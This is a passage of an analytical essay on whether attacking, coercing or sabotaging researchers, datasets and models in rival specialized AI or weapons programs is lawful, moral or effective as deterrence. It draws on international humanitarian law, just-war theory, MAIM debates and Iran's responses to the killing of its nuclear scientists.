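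The main text of the ICRC's guidance treats weapons researchers as protected, but a footnote records that some experts doubted this in extreme cases where one civilian's expertise might decide a war, and they gave the nuclear scientists of the Second World War as an example. Even if this exception exists, it would rarely cover researchers on a specialized AI program. A better drone or submarine detector may help win battles, but one engineer's work on it seems very unlikely to decide a war.

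Lawyers also disagree about what to do when a case is unclear. Schmitt would lean toward finding direct participation, since that gives civilians a reason to stay away from the fighting. This reasoning fits someone who assembles roadside bombs better than an AI engineer, who may not know who uses a model or for what. The ICRC would presume that the person is protected. The American approach, described in Krebsbach's *Totality of the Circumstances* (2017), weighs all the circumstances instead of applying the ICRC's fixed tests. But the Pentagon has moved closer to the ICRC on doubtful cases. The Department of Defense's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* announces expanded guidance on identifying lawful targets, and commanders must now presume that people are civilians unless the available information indicates otherwise.

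A scientist who has become a lawful target may still be protected from attack at home. Civilians lose protection only "for such time as" they participate in hostilities. The ICRC applies this to each hostile act separately, while Schmitt and the Pentagon reject a "revolving door" that would protect people between repeated acts. An attacker who strikes an apartment block must also weigh the expected deaths of families and neighbors against the military advantage. That advantage is hard to estimate in Iran's case, although the law judges attackers by what they could reasonably expect beforehand.

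Potential replacements have a stronger claim to protection. The lawyers at Just Security say an attacker may not target a country's future leaders before they take up a military role. By the same logic, a doctoral student who might one day join a weapons program is still a civilian.

### Is a dataset an object?

The rules on targeting protect civilian "objects." If a dataset is an object, an enemy is forbidden to erase it unless it is a military objective, meaning that it contributes effectively to military action and that destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. If it isn't an object, erasing it might not count as an attack.

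Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts thought that data are not objects in the ordinary sense of the word, according to *Scenario 12* from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defense center. They relied partly on the ICRC's 1987 commentary on Additional Protocol I, which describes an object as something visible and tangible, according to CCDCOE's *Military objectives*. Mačák argues in *Military Objectives 2.0* that data should count as objects because, like a building, they can be altered and destroyed. Critics add that the commentary's description was meant only to distinguish things from aims, since "objective" can mean either, and was written without computers in mind.

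Heather Harrison Dinniss, a legal scholar based in Sweden, suggests a compromise in which code that makes a machine work would count as an object, but content such as text or records would not. Training data would then be unprotected content. Model weights are harder to classify because they are stored as numbers, but they seem closer to code because the system can't do its job without them.

*International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, found that only 11 states had addressed whether data counts as an object under international humanitarian law. Seven said it does, two (Israel and Denmark) said it does not, and two were undecided. States also disagree about whether an operation that only disables a system is an attack. France says it is, even if the damage is temporary, while Israel requires physical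 harm.

The table applies the two views to operations against data in wartime.

| Operation | If data are not an object | If data are an object |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing a navy's submarine recordings | Not an attack | Lawful attack, unless the civilian harm would be excessive |
| Erasing a drug company's protein measurements | Not an attack | Usually an unlawful attack on a civilian object |
| Corrupting medical data so that patients are harmed | Unlawful attack, because it injures civilians | Unlawful attack |
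| Copying any of these | Not an attack | Not an attack |

So the dispute matters mainly for civilian data. An operation that is not an attack can still be unlawful, because commanders must take constant care to spare civilians. Biggio and Kastelic say in one place that such operations may be directed only at military objectives, but elsewhere treat them as exempt from that limit. If the limit applies, it would protect the drug company whichever side of the dispute is right.

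Corrupting data is more likely than erasing it to count as an attack, because people act on false data. Even the states that deny that data are an object accept that changing data can be an attack if it will foreseeably hurt someone. Tampering with a widely used software library is indiscriminate, and therefore illegal, if it counts as an attack and the attacker can't limit the harm to a military target.

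Treating data as an object can also help an attacker, because a military dataset then becomes a lawful target separate from the building that houses it. The attacker may even have to choose the dataset if erasing it would bring a similar advantage and endanger fewer civilians than bombing the building.

The ICRC wants to protect at least essential civilian data, such as medical and tax records. Its list of such data would probably leave out most training data. In 2025, the ICRC went further and treated data as property in a new commentary on the Fourth Geneva Convention. A generally favorable review on Just Security called that conclusion potentially premature.

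### Can military research make a campus a target?

American and Israeli strikes hit more than 30 Iranian academic and research institutions in the spring of 2026, according to Iran's science minister. One was Imam Hossein University, which has close ties to the Revolutionary Guard. Israel's military called the campus a "civilian cover" for weapons development. In *As Iran shows, dual-use research risks making campuses military targets*, Ramezani (2026) fears that such claims will strip universities of their protection, because the claims rest on secret intelligence that outsiders cannot check. Iran's universities now have to choose between giving up research that might make them targets and continuing work the country considers essential.

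Qaiumzadeh and Gordafarid (2026), in *Universities are not military targets*, reply that universities shouldn't have to change their research to avoid attack. Research with both civilian and military uses is normal everywhere. The European Union, for instance, has proposed allowing it in the research funding program that begins in 2028. If potential military use were enough to justify an attack, most of the world's research universities would be permanent targets.

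They are right about that, but they wrongly ask whether a university is "directly participating in military operations," which is a test for people. A building becomes a military objective through its nature, location, purpose or use, provided that destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. This test can be easier to meet. A laboratory that builds guidance systems for the army's drones may be a lawful target even though nobody in it is taking a direct part in hostilities. In case of doubt, Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to presume that a school or similar building is civilian.

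The test applies to each building separately, so one weapons laboratory does not make the library or dormitories targets. A shared computing center, such as the one bombed at Sharif University, is harder to judge. If the army uses it, it may be a military objective, but the attacker must weigh the harm to its civilian users. That harm includes the loss of their research data if the state counts data as an object; otherwise, the state would count only harm to people and damage to buildings and machines.

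Iran's response shows how quickly the argument can spread. After the first strikes on its universities, the Revolutionary Guard declared all Israeli and American universities in the region legitimate targets until it had hit two of them in retaliation, and told people to stay at least a kilometer away from them. The American University of Beirut moved its teaching online for two days. The threat had no good legal basis, because international law allows otherwise illegal reprisals only in very narrow circumstances, to make an enemy stop breaking the law, and never as revenge.

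The requirement that an attack offer a definite military advantage may protect small AI projects better than other military research. Destroying a laser laboratory can deprive a weapons program of equipment that takes years to replace. But if an AI team keeps copies of its data and code elsewhere, an attacker would gain so little from bombing its office that the strike would be hard to justify.

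## Can killing or coercing researchers be morally justified?

Many philosophers think that killing a researcher can be morally right, but only if the researcher knowingly contributes a lot to a grave wrong and nothing milder would prevent it. These conditions would almost never hold for a specialized AI program in peacetime. Blackmail, threats and kidnapping do less harm than killing and so are easier to justify, but researchers who have done nothing wrong have a right not to be subjected to them either.

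The law lets soldiers on both sides of a war kill each other, although at least one side is usually in the wrong, so legality does not settle whether killing or coercing researchers can be morally justified.

### The argument for killing a researcher

The strongest argument has four steps:

1. The program threatens innocent people with grave and wrongful harm.
2. The researcher knowingly contributes to that threat.
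3. Attacking the researcher would avert the harm.
4. No milder means would avert it.

The conclusion is that the researcher is liable to attack, meaning that an attack would not violate the researcher's rights. In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan (2005) distinguishes being liable from deserving to die. If someone deserves to die, there is a reason to kill them even when nobody else is in danger, but a person is liable only when somebody has to suffer and it is fairer that the person responsible should suffer than an innocent one.

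The four steps closely match the conditions in McMahan's *Killing in War* (2009), which also requires the killing to be proportionate to the threat. In *Duty and Liability*, Tadros (2012) objects that McMahan's responsibility condition is too restrictive.

### Guns and food

The traditional view owes most to Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars*, a 1977 book that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls extraordinarily influential. Walzer argues that armies may attack soldiers because soldiers have made themselves dangerous, but must spare civilians because civilians are harmless. He makes an exception for munitions workers because they supply what soldiers need to fight, unlike farmers, who grow the food that everyone needs. An enemy may therefore attack munitions workers in the factory, but not at home.

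According to Bazargan (2017) in *Noncombatant Immunity and War-Profiteering*, Walzer still protects scientists and engineers because they are not dangerous themselves, however much they contribute. This is hard to reconcile with the exception for munitions workers, since the engineer who designs a guided shell surely contributes more than the worker who packs it. A paper on military ethics, *May the Well-Being of Non-Combatants*, avoids the problem by counting both munitions workers and "programmers of weapons systems" as combatants.

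Fabre (2009), in *Guns, Food, and Liability to Attack in War*, points out that an army also needs food, shelter and medical care to fight. According to Bazargan, Fabre thinks that civilians who contribute to a war are immune from attack only because most wars have both just and unjust aims, and civilians typically can't know which of them their work serves.

McMahan rejects Walzer's starting point, because a person fighting off a murderer is dangerous but has done nothing to lose the right to life. He holds that people become legitimate targets through their responsibility for a threat of unjust harm, so a soldier fighting a just war is not a legitimate target, while a scientist who serves an unjust one may be. In *Who is Morally Liable to be Killed in War*, McMahan (2011) argues that most civilians on the unjust side are still not legitimate targets, because one person's vote or taxes make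 almost no difference to the war.

In *Assassination* (2014), Tamar Meisels considers nuclear scientists, weighing the moral objections to assassination against the uncertain status of munitions workers. Meisels concludes that scientists who help make weapons may sometimes be liable to direct attack.

Walzer asks what kind of work people do, Fabre what they could know about its purpose, and McMahan whether they are responsible for an injustice. If a country builds a submarine detector to protect itself from a hostile neighbor's missiles, McMahan's theory may give the engineers full protection, because the threat they pose is just. But the neighbor decides whether to send assassins, and it will naturally disagree that the threat is just.

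### A danger that may be years away

Walzer rejects preventive attacks, but allows a state to strike first when it faces a "sufficient threat." The enemy must clearly intend to do harm and be actively preparing for it, and waiting must greatly increase the risk. Walzer thinks Israel's first strike in June 1967 met this standard. Egypt had massed troops on the border, closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships and announced that in a war it would aim to destroy Israel.

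An ordinary arms race does not meet the standard unless one side breaks an agreed limit, and no treaty limits submarine detectors.

Walzer has also proposed looser rules for force short of war, such as no-fly zones and blockades, against brutal regimes with a record of aggression. Garren (2016), in *Science Under the Gun*, asks why those rules would not allow assassination too, since blockades kill people. If killing scientists failed to stop a program, the same reasoning might allow an attacker to kill their spouses and children, the drivers who deliver materials, or students who plan to enter the field. Garren concludes that a state may use force short of war only where war itself would be justified. The killings of Iranian scientists up to 2012 were wrong by this standard, because Iran had not attacked and was not about to.

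The June 2025 attack divides opinion more. Blunt (2025), in *Do states have a right to pre-emptive self-defence?*, accepts that a nuclear-armed Iran would threaten Israel's existence, but doubts that Israel had exhausted the alternatives, because the 2015 nuclear deal had shown that diplomacy had a chance. An essay in the Catholic World Report, *Preventive war and the U.S. attack on Iran*, finds that Israel has a strong case for just cause and the United States a weaker one.

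These arguments concern a weapon that could destroy a small country. Few specialized AI programs could do comparable harm, though one that designed a contagious virus might. The harm from drone guidance or submarine detection is smaller and less certain.

A state that accepts preventive killing must accept that its rivals may reason the same way. Rehman (2025), in *The Battle for Brilliant Minds*, warns that China might one day abduct or harm American AI scientists. Some of the Iranian scientists did work that had both civilian and military uses, and Rehman notes that the argument for killing them could also apply to AI researchers.

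### What the researcher knew

Two of McMahan's examples are relevant to research that has several uses. In the first, a careful driver loses control of a well-maintained car and is about to hit a pedestrian. McMahan thinks the pedestrian may kill the driver if there is no other escape, because the driver chose to do something that carries a small, known risk to others. In the second, a villain has secretly wired a stranger's phone to a bomb, and the stranger is about to press a button and kill someone. The stranger is not liable to be killed, because nobody could expect a phone call to set off a bomb.

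Someone who trains a protein model for medicine falls between these two cases. Researchers know that such a model might help someone make a toxin, but most expect it to produce drugs. If a small, foreseeable risk were enough for liability, much of modern biology would be open to attack. McMahan softens this result by treating liability as a matter of degree, so that less responsible people are liable to less harm. Garren draws a firmer line, holding that even a biologist working on a deadly germ that others could easily turn into a weapon remains immune unless they have a harmful purpose. A state may watch such a person but not kill them. Garren's rule seems better suited to mixed research, because an attacker can nearly always imagine a misuse.

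However, a researcher is not excused just because someone else would use the weapon. McMahan imagines an official who invents legal arguments for torture and leaves the torturing to others. The official is still liable because the arguments help cause the torture. An engineer who knowingly adapts a drone to hunt civilians is liable in much the same way.

Some researchers cannot refuse to do the work. Bazargan describes coercion and indoctrination as partial excuses for young soldiers, and coercion would also partly excuse a programmer whose government has threatened their family. On McMahan's theory, such an excuse reduces liability but does not necessarily remove it.

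Responsibility also depends on how many people share the work. McMahan observes that the more people contribute to a threat, the less each one usually adds and the less good it does to kill any of them. By this reasoning, an engineer at a company with thousands of employees has much stronger moral protection than a member of a team of twenty. Researchers on a specialized program are tempting targets because their teams are small, and this can also make them more liable.

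But this can't count for much on its own. Beebee and Kaiserman show in *Causal Contribution in War* that the size of a person's contribution depends on circumstances such as whether a backup exists. An engineer who was the only one able to label sonar recordings would contribute less, and perhaps be less liable, once a colleague learned to do it, even though the engineer's own conduct had not changed.

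### What a killing has to prevent

Whether killing scientists works affects whether it can be morally justified. McMahan holds that even guilty people cannot be liable to be killed if killing them would be ineffective. Nobody has shown how much the killings in Iran delayed its program, and killing someone who has already finished an AI system might prevent only later improvements to it.

A short delay can justify a killing only if the attacker uses the time to avert the harm, for example by developing an antidote. Otherwise the killing only postpones the harm, though the delay has some value if the rival might change its mind.

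Attackers may also hope that killing one researcher will frighten others into quitting. This is harder to justify than killing someone defensively, to stop their own contribution, because it uses the victim's death as a tool. McMahan suggests that killing to intimidate others may be permissible only if the victim is significantly to blame. Israel was using earlier deaths partly in this way when it warned surviving Iranian scientists in June 2025 that they might be next.

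Relatives and neighbors have done nothing to make themselves liable to attack, so their deaths count fully against an attack. The June 2025 strikes killed about six civilians for each scientist on Israel's list. Attackers kill fewer bystanders with a gun or a small bomb, as in the earlier killings, but one of those attacks also killed a driver in 2012.

Some philosophers object to even precise attacks on people at home. After Israel blew up pagers carried by members of the Lebanese group Hezbollah in 2024, Walzer called the attack illegitimate because the victims were not mobilized or fighting. INSS's *Israel's Pager Attack and Just War Theory* (2024) argues instead that the attack was much less problematic than most attacks on terrorists, which use more firepower and kill more civilians. Walzer's objection would apply even more strongly to killing a programmer at home, who is a civilian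 and not a member of an armed group.

### One protein team, judged twice

In a hypothetical case, two countries are at peace, and a team of twenty in one of them is training a protein model. Most of the team want new medicines, but the army partly funds the work and wants a toxin. A foreign intelligence agency is considering whether to kill any of three team members. The permissive view in the table follows McMahan, and the restrictive view follows Garren.

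| Team member | Permissive view | Restrictive view |
|---|---|---|
| Lead designer, who supports the weapon | Liable, if the killing would avert an unjust attack | Immune in peacetime; liable in a war while building the toxin for use |
| Data engineer, whose family the security service has threatened | Liable to less harm, because of the threats | Immune in peacetime; a doubtful case in war |
| Chemist, who knows only about the medicines | Immune | Immune |

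Even on the permissive view, the agency has a case for killing only the designer, and the case depends on the odds. Say there is a 50% chance that the team would produce a working toxin, a 10% chance that the army would then use it in an unjust attack, and a 30% chance that the designer's death would prevent this. The chance that the killing averts an attack is

$$0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.015,$$

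or 1.5%. If the attack would kill 10,000 people, the killing saves 150 lives on average. Someone who holds the permissive view might accept this even if a bomb at the designer's home would also kill six neighbors. Someone who holds the restrictive view would answer that the agency is 98.5% likely to kill seven people for nothing, six of them certainly innocent.

If the chance that the army would use the toxin is 0.1% instead of 10%, the bombing would save an average of only 1.5 lives, fewer than it would kill. An agency can hardly tell from abroad which figure is right, and frightened governments tend to choose the higher one. In 1944 the United States was ready to shoot Werner Heisenberg to stop Germany from building an atomic bomb, though Germany was nowhere near building one.

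The agency would also be judging its own case. *Assassination and Targeted Killing* (2006) argues that killing a named noncombatant without due process is murder, and suggests either court review or a trial in the suspect's absence. It concedes, citing Meisels, that neither is easy to do consistently. Even so, a court might ask how the agency arrived at the 10% figure.

The restrictive view is the better guide in peacetime because it rules out killing someone on a guess about a distant attack. But Garren's version is too strict if it requires a state to wait until an attack is imminent. If the agency had solid evidence that the army had chosen a target and needed only the designer's last month of work, Walzer's "sufficient threat" would be the better standard. Tobey expects that a state that feared for its existence would probably override moral objections anyway.

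The agency could threaten or kidnap the designer instead. If the designer is liable to be killed, these lesser harms are also permissible, and the agency should prefer them if they would work. The engineer might be liable to some pressure, but one government is already threatening the engineer, and a second threat could leave no safe choice. Threatening the designer's children is wrong on either view, because they are not responsible for anything.

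### Corrupting the science instead

Altering the team's data seems much easier to defend than murder because it would kill nobody at first. But the same model is also used in medicine, so patients might receive treatments based on false results.

Flawed research has reached patients without any saboteur. Researchers at Duke University published a method that used the activity of genes in a tumor to predict which chemotherapy would work. Duke enrolled more than 100 cancer patients in trials based on the method before ending them in 2010. Two outside statisticians, Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, had pointed out serious errors years earlier, and federal investigators later found that one of the researchers had used false data. The problem lasted that long even though the work was public and outsiders were checking it, and a secret program would have fewer critics.

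Corrupting purely military data can also kill outsiders. A detector trained on mislabeled recordings might mistake a neutral submarine for an enemy one, and a drone with a faulty vision system might hit a house. The saboteur would share responsibility for those deaths. Stealing the data or openly deleting it is morally safer, because nobody then relies on a false result.

If a saboteur learns that a hospital is using the corrupted data, warning the hospital would probably expose the operation, but staying silent would make the saboteur knowingly responsible for any harm the data causes to patients.

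Secret operations can damage trust in science far beyond their target. In 2011, the CIA used a vaccination campaign in Pakistan as cover for collecting DNA in its search for Osama bin Laden. The economists Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann found that news of the ruse reduced childhood vaccination by 23% to 39% in the districts with the most support for Islamist parties, compared with those with the least. Tampering with a shared scientific database might do similar harm, since researchers who stopped trusting it would have to repeat each other's measurements or do without them.

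Corrupting data is therefore easiest to defend when only a weapons program uses the data and the fault makes the system fail safely. Both conditions are hard for an outsider to arrange.

### Hiring researchers away

Necessity requires an attacker to consider milder means first, such as offering researchers jobs. After the Second World War, the United States brought in more than 1,600 of Nazi Germany's leading technologists under Operation Paperclip, according to Rehman. They helped build American rockets, but the program was morally controversial because of what some of them had done under Hitler. The Soviet Union was more coercive, and in one operation its troops put about 3,000 German specialists, along with their families, on trains heading east and accepted no excuses.

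In 2007 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that the CIA had also been encouraging Iranian nuclear experts to defect for about two years, and that only a handful had. Recruitment can be dangerous for the recruit. Shahram Amiri, an Iranian nuclear scientist, disappeared in Saudi Arabia in 2009 and turned up in the United States. American officials said he had come willingly, but he claimed that the CIA had kidnapped him. He returned to Iran in 2010, and Iran hanged him in 2016.

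Visas can work on a larger scale if governments issue them. Rehman reports that more than 100,000 information technology specialists left Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The Biden administration proposed easing visa rules for highly educated Russians, but most of the emigrants ended up in Central Asia or in countries such as Georgia and Armenia, largely because the West would not admit them. Russia has since lured many back with cheap mortgages and exemption from the draft. Rehman also proposes admitting the families of the most valuable researchers, so that their home governments can't threaten the relatives.

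Expelling a researcher can have the opposite effect. In 1955 the United States deported the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, whom it had falsely accused of spying, and he later founded China's missile program.

Export controls can cover knowledge as well as goods. American rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen in the United States as an export to that person's country. Rehman would also ban Americans from working for Chinese AI companies. But researchers in a small program can learn most of what they need from published papers, so such controls would mainly slow projects that depend on rare expertise or equipment.

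Developers can also keep dangerous data out of a model. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the genome model's training data. This helps only while the missing data are hard to get elsewhere, and many virus genomes are already public. Withholding would help more with new, unpublished laboratory measurements.

Defenders of killing may reply that these alternatives are too slow. That is sometimes true, since a visa program won't stop a team that is a month from finishing. But a state that attacks years in advance can't easily claim it has no time. The case for force grows stronger as the remaining time shrinks, and the attack also becomes less preventive.

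A better reply is that the alternatives can be coercive too. Bans on foreign work restrict people's freedom, and Garren notes that embargoes and sanctions often kill large numbers of people. A broad embargo may therefore do more harm than one assassination, mostly to people unconnected to the program. This is a reason to choose narrow controls, but it doesn't support killing a researcher who might accept a good job abroad.

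The threatened state may also have to accept some harm or expense itself. McMahan imagines someone who is about to paralyze you completely but bears very little responsibility for the threat. You could stop them by paralyzing them completely, or by a method that leaves them the use of their arms but makes you lose a finger. McMahan thinks you must accept the loss of the finger, though you would not have to if the attacker were fully to blame. A navy that fears a submarine detector is in a similar position, since most of the engineers who build it are at worst slightly responsible for any unjust attack. If quieter submarines would keep its crews safe, the navy should pay for them instead of harming the engineers.

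## Would attacks on people, data and code deter a rival or provoke it?

Threats against people, data and code would probably deter few rivals from pursuing specialized AI programs, because rivals would rarely know what triggers an attack and attackers would rarely know which programs to hit. Actual attacks have provoked responses. After attacks on its nuclear program, Iran enriched more uranium and gave inspectors less access. Its attempts at violent retaliation mostly failed until open war began in 2025.

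### What a threat needs to work

A navy that doesn't want to pay for quieter submarines might hope to stop a rival's submarine detector just by threatening to sabotage it. Deterrence of this kind works only under certain conditions:

- Known limits: the rival knows what it must not do.
- Visible violations: the attacker can tell when the rival does it anyway.
- Credible threats: the rival believes that the attacker would really act.
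- Attacks that work: the damage would be bad enough to outweigh what the rival hopes to gain.

The rival also has to believe that the attacker will leave it alone if it complies, since otherwise it gains nothing by stopping. Reassuring the attacker matters too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that fear of a rival's AI is especially likely to lead to preventive war if the rival can't credibly promise not to use it for domination.

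### The dispute over MAIM

MAIM's critics think it fails most of these conditions even for giant AI projects. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack is an unmistakable act, the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it, and the victim's own weapons would survive and reach their targets. The weapons also don't launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. Wildeford and Delaney conclude that AI sabotage clearly lacks four of the seven features (a clear limit, visibility, attribution and mutual understanding) and may lack the other three.

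The missing limit is probably the most serious of these, because an AI project advances in small steps and no single step looks big enough to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does include a limit: a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without people. They add that vague limits can deter too. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a very destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. That is a fair point, although rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone.

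*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) focuses on the difficulty of observing a rival's AI progress. Spies who see China stockpiling chips might conclude that it is racing ahead when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. They might also miss a better algorithm, as American officials apparently did before DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Arnold worries that this uncertainty could give each side a reason to attack first, for fear that the other will attack on a mistaken suspicion.

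Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) saw part of this problem and want states to find ways of telling dangerous projects from acceptable ones, so that nobody attacks a data center that merely runs a chatbot. Hendrycks and Khoja say that bad intelligence makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also think a project would take months or years to get from automated research to superintelligence, which would give rivals time to notice. But Arnold points out that for a "far future" in which AI needs less computing power or less centralization, the MAIM proposal relies on inspection tools that don't exist yet. Many specialized programs already need less of one or the other.

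Other critics doubt that anyone would carry out the threat. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* summarizes an earlier critique by Mazarr, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, all of the American research institute RAND. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about the other side's progress would seldom be good enough to justify a war. They warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is itself the aggressive act and that norms will change once governments understand this. Norms may change for superintelligence, but few governments would accept that a specialized program, such as one that detects submarines, is a bid for total dominance.

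### Why losing the program may not be enough

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also argue that the threat may be too weak even if the rival believes it. A state loses its program whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope the program survives.

Say that the program is worth $V$ to the rival, that the attacker has a probability $p$ of finding it and destroying it, and that an attack costs the rival an additional $X$ in wasted money, dead staff or anything else. Continuing is worth

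$$(1 - p)V - pX,$$

and stopping is worth nothing. The threat therefore deters the rival only if

$$X > \frac{1 - p}{p}\,V.$$

If the attacker has an 80% chance of finding the program and a 50% chance of destroying it once found, $p$ is 0.4, and the additional cost must be more than 1.5 times the program's value.

A frontier developer may have put tens of billions of dollars into a data center, so it has a lot to lose if sabotage wastes that investment. The same threat is weak against a small program, which has hardly any money to waste. This may be why killing researchers can look more useful as a threat than deleting their files. A death is a loss that no spare copy can undo, but it also gives the rival a reason to take revenge.

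Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some states might continue despite the threats. They think the threats would still help, because a rival that ignores every warning has revealed its intentions, and because governments that can sabotage each other have a reason to agree on inspections. The argument about inspections seems right for large projects, but inspectors probably could not visit every office that has ten gaming cards.

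Two RAND proposals would rely on resilience instead. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects and to spread out and protect their own, so that an attack would achieve little. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly want to discourage conflict by making the whole AI industry more resilient. Protecting a giant data center is expensive, but a small program can get much of the same protection from an offline copy of its data and a second person who knows how to use it.

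### Small programs and silent warnings

When an interviewer for Lawfare asked whether AI that is superhuman in only one field would trigger sabotage under MAIM, Hendrycks said it would depend. Another defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, said the vulnerable projects are those that need a vast concentration of computing power. The same commenter suggested that states might agree to keep their computing centralized even when they no longer have to, because each would feel safer if it could watch the other. A navy seems unlikely to move its sonar team into a huge building to make it easier for an enemy to watch.

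Secrecy also makes it harder to deter a rival with cyber weapons. A state can show what a missile can do by testing it in public, but War on the Rocks notes that a cyber weapon often loses its value once its owner reveals it, because the other side can fix the weakness. The attacker may therefore have to give up the weapon to deter anyone with it.

A victim doesn't learn much from a secret attack either. Fast16 altered engineers' nuclear simulations, and Symantec suspects that the engineers blamed their software. If they did, the sabotage can't have deterred them. To be deterred, a victim may not need to know who the saboteur was, but it does need to know that it was sabotaged and what it would have to stop doing to avoid more sabotage.

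### Fifty-four suspects

Suppose that a country has 1,000 research groups working on specialized AI and that five of them are building something dangerous. A foreign intelligence agency correctly flags 80% of the dangerous groups and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will flag

$$0.80 \times 5 + 0.05 \times 995 = 4 + 49.75 \approx 54$$

groups, and only four of them are dangerous. The chance that any one flagged group is dangerous is

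$$\frac{4}{53.75} \approx 7\%.$$

These figures are invented, but an agency that correctly cleared 95% of harmless groups would be doing well, and 13 of every 14 groups it flagged would still be harmless, because harmless groups far outnumber dangerous ones. If the country had only ten AI projects, all enormous, and five were dangerous, the same agency would flag an average of four dangerous projects and 0.25 harmless ones, so about 94% of the projects it flagged would be dangerous.

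An attacker that went after all 54 groups would harm about 50 that had done nothing threatening, or around 1,000 researchers if each group has 20 people. It would also miss one of the five dangerous groups.

A second, independent check of the same quality on the 54 groups would leave the agency with about 3.2 dangerous groups and 2.5 harmless ones. More than half of its suspects would then be dangerous, but the two checks together would have missed nearly two of the original five. The second check is also unlikely to be independent. If both checks flag groups with military funding, both will wrongly flag a university team that makes medical sonar with a navy grant.

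False alarms also weaken deterrence. A harmless group that is attacked has no dangerous project to abandon. If its government sees that harmless groups are attacked anyway, it may decide that holding back won't make it any safer.

### Iran's new law and its richer uranium

The clearest political response to a scientist's death came in December 2020, when Iran's parliament passed a law less than a week after the killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. The law ordered the government to produce 120 kilograms of 20% enriched uranium a year, about half of what one bomb would need after further enrichment. It also called for at least 1,000 more advanced centrifuges at Natanz within three months. Unless other countries lifted certain sanctions, Iran would stop applying the agreement that gave inspectors their widest access.

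According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Passes Nuclear Law*, Fakhrizadeh's killing likely accelerated the law. It can't have been the only cause, because lawmakers had first proposed the bill in August, as VOA reported. The law's title, as translated in USIP's *New Iran Law Accelerating Enrichment*, is about lifting sanctions and doesn't mention Fakhrizadeh. President Hassan Rouhani opposed the bill, but the killing probably made it much harder to resist. Without the killing, he might have delayed or softened the bill.

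Iran began enriching uranium to 20% in January 2021. In February it cut back inspections, although, according to USIP, it agreed to keep the recordings from cameras at its declared nuclear sites for three months. So an attack meant to slow the program probably contributed to a law that made it harder to monitor, which is a considerable loss for a state that has to decide whom to attack next.

The link is stronger for the events of April 2021. On April 11, an explosion destroyed the power supply at Natanz and damaged centrifuges. Two days later, Iran announced that it would add 1,000 centrifuges and enrich uranium to 60%, according to USIP. Dawn's *Iran says 60pc enrichment move response to Israel’s ‘terrorism’* (2021) quotes Rouhani as telling Israel that this was "a response to your malice."

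The December law had required enrichment to only 20%, so the jump to 60% was a new decision, and Iran immediately gave the sabotage as its reason. But SIPRI's *Why is Iran producing 60 per cent-enriched uranium?* notes that Iran was then in talks in Vienna about reviving the 2015 nuclear deal. Richer uranium gave its negotiators something to trade, and Iran might have found another excuse to produce it. The sabotage very likely explains the timing and may explain the decision. Because it was an attack on machinery, it is weaker evidence of how states react to the loss of people or data.

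### Bombs, plots and the Weizmann Institute

Iran's violent responses are harder to tie to particular attacks. On February 13, 2012, a month after a magnetic bomb killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan in Tehran, a motorcyclist stuck a magnetic bomb to an Israeli embassy car in New Delhi and wounded the wife of Israel's defense attaché. The same day, police in Tbilisi, Georgia, defused a bomb under an Israeli embassy car there. The next day, explosives went off, apparently by accident, in a Bangkok house that a group of Iranians had rented. A Thai court later convicted two of them.

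Iran denied any part in the attacks. The similar method and the short interval make revenge for the scientists quite likely. Another possible motive is revenge for Imad Mughniyeh, a commander of the Lebanese group Hezbollah whom Israel is thought to have killed in 2008, since February 12 was the anniversary of his death. In July 2012 a bomb in Burgas, Bulgaria, killed five Israeli tourists and their bus driver. An American official told *The New York Times* that this was retaliation for the scientists, though investigators blamed Hezbollah, which had its own reasons for an attack.

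More recent alleged plots seem to copy Israel's choice of nuclear scientists as targets. In October 2024 Israel announced the arrest of seven residents of East Jerusalem, accusing them of planning to murder an Israeli nuclear scientist for Iran. It accused another man of agreeing to kill a scientist for $100,000. These claims come from a government at odds with Iran, and the plots' connection to any one Iranian death is weak. Fakhrizadeh had died four years earlier, Iran and Israel were by then firing missiles at each other, and the seven had allegedly also agreed to kill a mayor.

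The most damaging response was an Iranian missile strike on the Weizmann Institute of Science in Rehovot on June 15, 2025, two days after Israel began its campaign against Iran's nuclear sites and scientists. The missiles hit a building full of life-science laboratories and a chemistry building still under construction. Nobody died, because the strike came at night, when the campus was nearly empty. The institute put the damage at several hundred million dollars.

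The fire destroyed research materials that had nothing to do with Israel's nuclear weapons, and money can't replace all of them. Eldad Tzahor, who studies how damaged hearts might regenerate, lost thousands of tissue samples from 22 years of work. Other groups lost cell lines, genetically modified animals and patient samples.

Iran would certainly have fired missiles at Israel that week even if no scientist had died, because Israel had also bombed Iran's nuclear plants and killed its top generals. The scientists' deaths can explain at most why Iran aimed at a research institute. Many Israeli scientists saw that strike as retaliation in kind, but even this is uncertain because the institute also works with Israeli arms companies.

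### When the victim did little

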